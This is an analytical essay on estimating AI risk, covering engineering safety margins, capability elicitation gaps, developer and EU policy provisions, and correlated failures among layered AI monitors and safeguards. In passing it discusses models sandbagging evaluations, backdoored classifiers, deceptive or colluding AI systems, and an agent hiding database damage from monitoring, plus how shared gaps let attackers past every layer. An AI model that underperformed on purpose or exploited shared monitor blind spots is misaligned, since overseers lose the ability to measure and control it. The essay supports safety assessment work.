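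Another objection is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary network is at least NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to work in every case. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and replies with an example from logic, a formula made of clauses, each of which fails for one in eight settings of its three variables. If the clauses were independent, a random setting would satisfy a three-clause formula with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. For one such formula that the center gives, the true figure is 62.5%. Nobody can efficiently calculate the true figure for large formulas, but the simple estimate is still reasonable for a randomly chosen formula.

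Training does not choose a network at random, so the simple estimate could be badly wrong for M. The center argues that the training process had access to whatever information shaped the network, so an estimator that follows the training could use it too. The center therefore aims for estimates that use as much information as the training process did. Such estimates may be enough to detect a model that deliberately plans harm.

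This reply limits who could use the method. Hilton acknowledges that an estimator may need someone to point out a backdoor, and Wu and colleagues expect that when an adversary chose the network, the estimator will need access to the process that selected it. The bank in Goldwasser's example has only the finished classifier, from a company that may have hidden a backdoor in it. Without a trustworthy record of the training, the bank could not get the explanation that the estimator needs.

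## Safety margins

The estimates of failure probability described so far can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Engineers have long allowed for such errors by building structures to bear more load than they expect. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the level a system is measured or allowed to reach and the level at which people expect harm. AI developers and regulators usually apply the idea as a gap between what a model can do in tests and what it would need to do to be dangerous.

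### Load and strength

The load on a structure, S, is the force applied to it, and its strength, R, is the force at which it breaks. The factor of safety is R/S. A crane cable that breaks at 25 tonnes and lifts 10 has a factor of 2.5. Aircraft designers commonly use 1.5, so a wing has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service.

This ratio does not give a probability of failure, because no two cables are equally strong and no two lifts are the same. Engineers therefore also use a measure that includes the variation. If μR and μS are the average strength and load, and σR and σS are their standard deviations, then

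β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²).

Suppose the cable's strength averages 25 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3, and the load averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Then β = 15/5 = 3. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.00135, or about once in 741 lifts. Doubling both standard deviations leaves the factor of safety at 2.5 but halves β to 1.5, which raises the probability of failure to 6.7%.

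The probability of failure for a given β depends on how the gap between strength and load is distributed. The table gives this probability for a normal distribution, a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) with the same mean and standard deviation, and the least favorable distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

| β | Normal | Heavier tails | Least favorable |
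|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.69% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.095% | 2.7% |

The heavier tails make failure about five times as likely as under the normal curve at β = 3, and about a million times as likely at β = 6. Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 therefore cuts the probability of failure by a factor of more than a million under the normal curve, but only by a factor of seven with the heavier tails. An engineer who has broken a few dozen cables knows the average and the spread quite well, but has almost no data on the tail.

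A margin also protects only against loads that the designers anticipated. Nuclear engineers call the worst conditions a plant must withstand its "design basis". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that all modern aircraft failures trace back to missed hazards or inadequate safety requirements, rather than to software that failed to meet its requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, and a larger structural margin would not have prevented its fatal crashes.

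Even a large safety factor can be meaningless if nobody understands the process behind it. On a space shuttle flight before the 1986 Challenger accident, hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which seals failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three, but the design did not allow for any erosion, and nobody knew what limited its depth. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning about this case that surviving such a deviation once does not guarantee surviving it again.

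### Load and strength in AI

At least three pairs of quantities can play these parts for an AI system:

| Margin in | Load | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | The level at which people expect harm |
| Attacker effort | The effort that real attackers will make | The effort that the system withstood in tests |
| Risk | The estimated probability of harm | The highest probability that people tolerate |

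A margin in effort is hard to establish because it depends on forecasting from hours of red-teaming. A margin in risk is closest to the engineering version, since it compares two probabilities. *Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators set limits for each type of harm and gives one in 100,000 as an illustration for AI-enabled biological weapons. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. The illustrative AI limit has no unit of time, unlike the nuclear one, so a regulator would have to add one before anyone could measure a margin against it.

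Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 a year and the developer's estimate is one in a million, a tenfold margin. If the error in the estimate, measured in orders of magnitude, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, then β = 2 and there is a 2.3% chance that the true risk is above the limit. If the standard deviation is 1, then β = 1 and the chance is 16%.

The risk averaged over all the possibilities is worse than that 16% suggests, because a few very bad possibilities dominate the average. With an error of this size, the average is about 14 in a million, which is above the limit of 10 in a million. The forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so a tenfold margin on a similar forecast would provide little protection.

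### The elicitation gap

Capability tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do, because evaluators may not draw out its full ability. The difference between the ability they draw out and the most the model can do is called the elicitation gap. Evaluators may write a poor prompt, give the model too few tools or stop too early. They may also test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and mistake a refusal for an inability.

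Anthropic (2023) acknowledged this problem in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It wrote that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". The policy dealt with the gap in several ways:

- A model counted as having a dangerous capability if it could gain it through extra training and better tools costing less than 1% of its original training.
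- Evaluators had to use a version trained to be as helpful as possible, so that refusals would not hide its abilities.
- Each attempt at a task had a budget of roughly $1,000, about what a human expert would cost for eight hours.
- A person had to read the records of failed attempts, in case the testing setup had caused the failure.
- A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve such a model.

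The model reached the warning level for autonomous capabilities if it passed at least half the tasks, which means three of the five the policy listed as examples. If a model gets ten independent attempts at each task, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it passes a given task 65% of the time and reaches the warning level 77% of the time. With a 5% chance per attempt, it reaches the warning level only 32% of the time. An attacker who can make 100 attempts at a task would almost certainly succeed with either model.

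Repetition alone can create a large gap. Angell and colleagues found that models that refused a request once often complied in at least one of 10,000 tries. These results concern willingness to answer rather than skill, so they don't show how large the gap is for difficult tasks. The gap also depends on the evaluators' methods and on what other people invent later, and a developer cannot assume it will be the same for the next model.

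A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A wider margin can cover the error from a weak prompt, which is probably moderate, but it is a poor remedy for sandbagging because the model's true ability could be at any level above its score.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), explicitly requires a safety margin. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may proceed only if all of them are.

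The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for three sources of error:

1. The danger itself may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be wrong, because evaluators drew too little out of the model or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
3. The safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them or switches them off.

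Other provisions limit some of these errors directly. Evaluators must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant misusers could, and must test it with the tools it is likely to have in use. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If a developer cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it must account for the added uncertainty. A developer that claims a new model needs less testing because it is about as safe as an existing one must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for errors in the comparison.

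None of these provisions sets the size of the margin, so one developer could leave a margin of 20% and another a factor of ten, and both could argue that they had complied. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote an example company framework based on the Code, and this too calls for "appropriate safety margins". A developer may also express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a factor of safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that developers' varied approaches make it hard to compare how well they estimate and reduce risks, and argued for more standardized risk tiers.

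Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical safety margin in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation it would take to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. If a model reached the warning level before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

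A model can use up much of the sixfold buffer between tests. If it is just below the alarm threshold at one test, it can grow fourfold before the next, reaching two-thirds of the danger level. That leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to cover both the elicitation gap and any error in the estimate of where danger begins. The policy also allowed Anthropic to replace a test that turned out to be too cautious, so an alarm did not always require a long pause.

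By contrast, the table of danger thresholds and protections in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, contains no numerical buffer. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause the harm in question. For sabotage by a misaligned AI system, this argument can at first rest mainly on what the system cannot do. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that this flexibility may lead developers to disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

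In a February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also stopped promising to meet the recommended standard regardless of what its competitors do. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Anthropic says these reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. The person who led the rewrite writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

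These are reasonable arguments against a badly chosen number. But if Anthropic disclosed its figures, an outsider could check whether it had tested a model after a fourfold increase. Checking whether an argument is strong is much harder. A Risk Report can still give readers a margin by stating how wrong the capability estimate would have to be to change the conclusion.

### How long a margin lasts

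A bridge's load may grow by a few percent a year. AI capabilities grow much faster, and one common measure of them is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every T months, a margin of a factor k lasts

log₂(k) × T.

Suppose hiding serious damage to the company's databases from its monitoring system would take a skilled person 40 hours, and tests give the current agent a time horizon of 10 hours. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the margin lasts eight months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and at that rate the margin lasts about six months. A tenfold margin would last only about 13 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one.

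This calculation applies to a company that keeps replacing its agent with the newest model, or to a developer that sets a threshold for its whole line of models. A deployed model does not improve at this rate by itself, although people may find better ways to use it.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows both levels exactly. Suppose instead that the tests understate the agent's horizon by half a doubling on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and that the danger level is uncertain by 0.4. The combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. At the time of the test, β = (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3. Each new model then uses up some of the margin, and with a doubling time of four months, the chance that the latest agent is past the danger level rises quickly:

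| Months since the test | β | Chance that the agent is past the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.135% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 16% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | −1 | 84% |

The margin nominally lasts eight months, but it will probably run out some time before then. To keep the chance that it has run out below 2.3%, the company must test again and have any new safeguards ready within two months, or within about six weeks at METR's doubling time.

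The same calculation works for effective compute, using an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy in which it grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. The old sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Between two reports six months apart, effective compute would grow threefold at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. A schedule based on growth, like the fourfold rule of 2023, adjusts automatically to the pace of progress. Anthropic's extra analyses partly make up for the lack of this adjustment in a calendar-based schedule.

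### Whether capability has a scale

A factor of safety makes sense for a cable because force has a zero point and equal units, so a 20-tonne load puts twice as much force on the cable as a 10-tonne load. Most test scores lack these properties. If a model scores 30% and the danger level is 90%, the ratio is three, but moving from 30% to 60% may take much less progress than moving from 60% to 90%. Replacing some easy questions with hard ones would change the ratio even if the model stayed the same. A model that already scores 30% can't have a fourfold margin below any danger level, because scores stop at 100%.

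Task length and effective compute have natural zeros and units, but harm need not rise steadily with either. A model might be able to help with four of the five difficult steps in a weapons project. It would seem to score 80%, but the project may be feasible only once the fifth step is solved, so the model's distance from danger depends on how hard that step is. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is similar. A model crosses it if it can replace a scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and being at a quarter of that level has no obvious meaning.

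The 50% success rate used to define the time horizon is also arbitrary. Someone who can try a task many times may need only one success, so a task well beyond the model's 50% horizon can still be within reach. A company that fears sabotage would care about a lower success rate, which gives a longer horizon and a smaller margin.

Time is probably the most useful common unit. The Code of Practice already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer said "We expect to reach the next tier in nine months, with a range of four to 18", a regulator could compare the margin with the time needed to prepare safeguards, even if other developers measured capability differently. The developer could also compare its earlier forecasts with what happened and use the errors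 to estimate σ. The Code requires a margin to account for the accuracy of past assessments, among other factors. But with only a handful of past models, a developer could estimate the typical error and learn almost nothing about rare, large errors, so a claim based on β = 3 would still depend on the assumed distribution.

A developer can therefore meet a requirement for a margin quite easily, but showing how much the margin lowers the risk takes a record of errors that few developers could have built up yet. This is easier when the margin applies to something the operator controls. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nuclear plants use protection envelopes, which keep pressure, temperature and similar quantities within fixed limits without detailed sensing of the core. Similarly, if the company can restore 1,000 deleted files an hour, it could block the agent from deleting more than 250 an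 hour. That fourfold margin is measured in files per hour, and a more capable agent would not reduce it unless it found a way around the block. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models because the developer doesn't know where customers will use them, so the company would have to set this limit itself.

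## Layered defenses and shared failures

A cap on deletions per hour is one barrier between the company's agent and a lost database. The company could also train the agent to refuse destructive requests, have a second AI model review each action, block certain commands with fixed rules, and ask an employee to approve anything unusual. Engineers call this approach defense in depth. Each layer is meant to prevent the harm by itself, so the system stays safe as long as one of them works. People often picture the layers as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

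Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea when describing their approaches to safety. They also give the arithmetic behind it. A single safeguard that fails one time in 100 leaves a 1% chance of harm. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. But if they always fail on the same occasions, the chance of harm is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

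For the agent, a layer fails when it lets a dangerous action through, so a 10% failure probability means it misses one dangerous action in ten.

### Correlation between two layers

Let A equal 1 when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and define B in the same way for the second layer. If each layer fails with probability p, A and B both have a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is P(both fail) − p², the difference between the true probability of a joint failure and the probability under independence. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

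P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037, or 3.7% instead of the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. When the first layer misses a dangerous action, the second also misses it 37% of the time. Adding the second layer therefore reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through by a factor of 2.7 rather than 10.

Correlation matters even more when the layers are reliable. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 times and ρ is still 0.3. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail together once in a million times, but the formula gives about 300 in a million. Each layer fails 100 times less often than before, but the pair fails only about 120 times less often, compared with 10,000 times if the failures were independent.

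For more than two layers, the correlation between pairs does not settle the answer. Here are two situations in which every layer fails 10% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.3:

- About 3.2% of dangerous actions get past every layer. On the rest, each layer fails 7% of the time, independently of the others.
- About 27% of dangerous actions are hard to recognize. Each layer misses 37% of these, independently of the others, and catches everything else.

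All ten layers would fail together 3.2% of the time in the first situation, but only about once in 77,000 times in the second. A developer could not tell which situation applied by measuring pairs of layers, even if they measured every pair perfectly.

### A cause that every layer shares

In a common-cause failure, several defenses fail at once for the same reason. Suppose someone labels a live database as a test copy. The agent, the reviewing model, the fixed rules and the employee all rely on that label, so the agent deletes the data and the other three allow it. Another layer that relied on the same label would also allow the deletion.

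*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that reliability engineers describe such failures with ratios like the beta factor. In its simplest form, a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer, and the remaining failures are independent. For n layers,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 0.1 and a β of 5%:

| Layers | Independent | 5% of failures shared | Fully dependent |
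|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% | 10% |

With a shared cause this small, the second layer still provides most of the reduction in joint failure probability that it would if the layers were independent. Layers after the third reduce it very little, and ten layers fail together 50 million times as often as they would if they were independent. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, includes a general theorem that no number of added layers can certify a joint failure probability below the probability of the common cause.

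To keep all its layers from failing together on more than one dangerous action in 100,000, the company has to get β below 0.01%. Correcting how staff label databases might lower β more than adding several monitoring models would.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, each team works from the same specification without talking to the others, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

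John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

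The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

In one extreme case, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never together with any Virginia program.

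About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that groups of three programs using a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average could not support a claim about any particular system.

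Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separation is not enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

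E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This happens even if the teams never communicate and share no training or textbooks.

In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Most inputs are easy for every program, while two rare kinds cause 60% and 70% of programs to fail, respectively.

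Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a majority vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, each program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the target is one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed because some inputs are harder than others. If there are inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail, adding voters can make the system worse, because a larger vote is more likely to reproduce the majority's mistake.

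### Deliberate diversity

A manager can also require the teams to work differently, for example by using different programming languages or methods of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θA and θB, a program made with each method fails jointly with probability

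E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. When it is, inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair is safer than two independent programs.

The same reasoning works for the agent's safeguards. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are deletions and half are changes to permissions. Type A monitors miss 1% of the deletions and 19% of the permission changes, while type B monitors miss 19% of the deletions and 1% of the permission changes. Each type misses 10% overall. If the monitors' errors are independent within each kind of action, 1.8% of dangerous actions get past two type A monitors, but 0.19% get past a pair with one of each type. The mixed pair is even better than two monitors that each miss 10% and whose errors are fully independent, which would let 1% through.

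Negative correlation between failures is possible in theory but hard to establish in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in one experiment they call contrived, and a positive one in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs. Measuring the negative correlation took 13 programs made with one method and 29 made with another, far more than an ordinary project would produce. They also warn that a diverse pair can be worse than a similar pair if one of the methods is much less reliable.

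If the reliability of the individual programs is held fixed, though, they expect deliberate diversity to help at least somewhat even when the correlation is positive. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies a closely related model to fault-finding procedures, which are more like AI monitors. The benefit of combining procedures again depends on how good each one is and how much their failures overlap.

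### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai asked which methods of making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They looked at seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
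- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among AI systems, then trains a new system on the combined result.

They then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques. In the table, "cost" means that developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance. "Jumps" means extreme or sudden gains in capability, and "deception" means that models start pretending to be aligned early in development. "Collusion" means that AI systems cooperate against their overseers. "Spillover" means emergent misalignment, where narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behavior in many other areas. "Checking"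 means that judging work is not much easier than doing it, and "generalization" means that a model extends its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way. "Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
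| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three adds little protection over using one. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In the table, the only condition that clearly causes both to fail is dangerous generalization, which also affects four of the other five techniques.

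The table records Dung and Mai's judgments rather than measurements, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It covers only a sample of techniques and conditions and omits monitoring and other safeguards that act after training. Some entries are also debatable given how Dung and Mai describe the techniques. They write that AI systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark the technique as safe from both. They also call jumps in capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but they mark that entry as unclear.

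This table is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of risk. A developer who proposes two techniques as separate layers should be able to name a plausible condition that would defeat one and leave the other working. The table can't give the probability of joint failure, because "Yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure and the table doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. It also doesn't show whether a technique that survives a condition would be strong enough to keep the system safe on its own.

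### Correlated errors in language models

If the company uses one language model to check another, it needs to know how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

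Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. When a monitor labels a dangerous action, its only possible wrong answer is "safe", so two monitors that both fail always agree. The percentages don't measure how often both fail, which is what matters for the company.

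The measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is closer to what the company needs. It compares the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers. For two equally reliable monitors that answer only "safe" or "dangerous", κ calculated from their answers to dangerous actions equals ρ. If both are right about 90% of these actions, independent monitors would agree on 82% of them. If they instead agree on 87.4%, κ is 0.3, and the two-layer formula again gives a joint failure probability of 3.7%.

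Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

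They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This can cancel much of the benefit of better monitors. For example, if two monitors' failure probabilities each fall from 10% to 5%, but the correlation between their failures rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability that both fail falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

More recent measurements also show substantial correlations, although their size varies with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If the same correlations held for monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, adding a second copy of the same model would reduce the misses to 8.2%, and adding a different model would reduce them to 4.8%.

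*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is only rough, because the human figures come from earlier work. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

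The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the interceptor program. These versions also had many failures in common. The paper cites another study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

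*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* summarizes earlier measurements of a complete set of safeguards around one language model. In those measurements, all 15 measurable pairs of layers tended to fail together, largely because some requests were harder for every layer.

### Voting and vetoes

The effect of shared errors also depends on how the company combines its layers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

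A safety system can avoid this by giving each layer a veto, so that one correct warning is enough to stop an action. Adding a layer then never lets more dangerous actions through, provided the other layers work as before. The drawback is more false alarms. If ten layers each block 1% of harmless actions, and these false alarms are independent, together they block 9.6%, or about 96,000 harmless actions a day for the company's agent. If all ten layers raised false alarms on the same actions, the number would be only 10,000. Diverse layers therefore protect better but make the system more annoying to use, and a company under pressure to keep its agent working may loosen them in response.

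### How a developer could show independence

Testing can easily reveal strong dependence between layers that fail often. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, a test with 1,000 such actions should produce about ten joint failures under independence and 37 if ρ is 0.3. But if each monitor misses only one in 1,000, the same test would almost certainly produce no joint failures under independence, and probably none even if ρ were 0.3.

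Showing that reliable layers are independent takes far more evidence than showing that each one is reliable. By the rule of three, about 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that one layer misses at most one dangerous action in 1,000. If two such layers were independent, they would both miss at most one dangerous action in a million, but confirming this directly would take about three million tests without a joint failure. At that point, the developer has tested the pair as a single system and no longer needs to assume independence. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise concludes that, for software on which lives depend, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels where engineers most want to assume it.

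A developer can test the second layer only on the dangerous actions that the first layer misses. This reduces the number of checks by the second layer, but not the number of realistic dangerous actions that the developer has to find or invent. Suppose the first layer sees 100,000 dangerous actions and misses 100, and the second layer catches all 100. Then, with 95% confidence, the second layer misses at most about 3% of what the first layer misses, so the pair misses at most about three dangerous actions in 100,000. Testing both layers on all 100,000 actions would support the same bound but require 99,900 more checks by the second layer, which is a large difference if that layer is a person.

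Even without evidence about whether the layers' failures are related, a developer can claim that all the layers fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails. If three layers miss 10%, 5% and 2% of dangerous actions, the whole system misses at most 2%, as long as the layers do not interfere with one another. Multiplying the three rates would give 0.01%, but the developer would need evidence about joint failures to justify that number.

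The developer can also look for shared causes directly. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers work out how several components could fail together and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. *SAGE* lists training data, base models, infrastructure, and definitions of what to block as things that layers of AI safeguards may share. By looking for such causes, the developer can find and remove one like the mislabeled database. This does not give an upper bound on β, because the developer may have missed other causes, and a correlation measured on ordinary cases does not apply to an attacker who looks for the gap that all the layers share.

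### Choosing layers that fail differently

Retraining the same model with a different random seed is among the cheapest and least useful ways to make a second monitor. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that differed only in their seeds and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

A second monitor from another developer probably helps more than one from the same developer, but the developer's name is a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. In the data from Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points in one collection and seven in the other. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Improvements ranged from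 three percentage points, in the setup whose errors were most like those of the judge it replaced, to ten points in the setup whose errors were least like them. With only six setups, this is suggestive at best.

Different training data should also help, for instance if one monitor learned from records of accidents in company networks and the other from general text. But customers rarely know what data went into a commercial model, so they cannot tell how much two models have in common. They can instead test both models on the same set of dangerous actions and count how many both miss.

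Barriers that do not use AI avoid some causes of failure. A fixed limit on deletions does not depend on whether a model understands a request, and persuasive text cannot change it. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that even systems built on different physical principles may share design faults, because their designers can find the same situations difficult. The people who wrote the deletion limit and the people who trained the monitor may both have forgotten that an agent can destroy a database by overwriting it with an old copy. An offline backup that the agent cannot reach would still protect the data, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the dangerous action, but it would not protect against leaked passwords.

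Diversity can also weaken other protections. Airbus used different versions of flight control software in its A320 family, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on that diversity. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using different versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defense against mistakes in the requirements, which all the teams would have shared.

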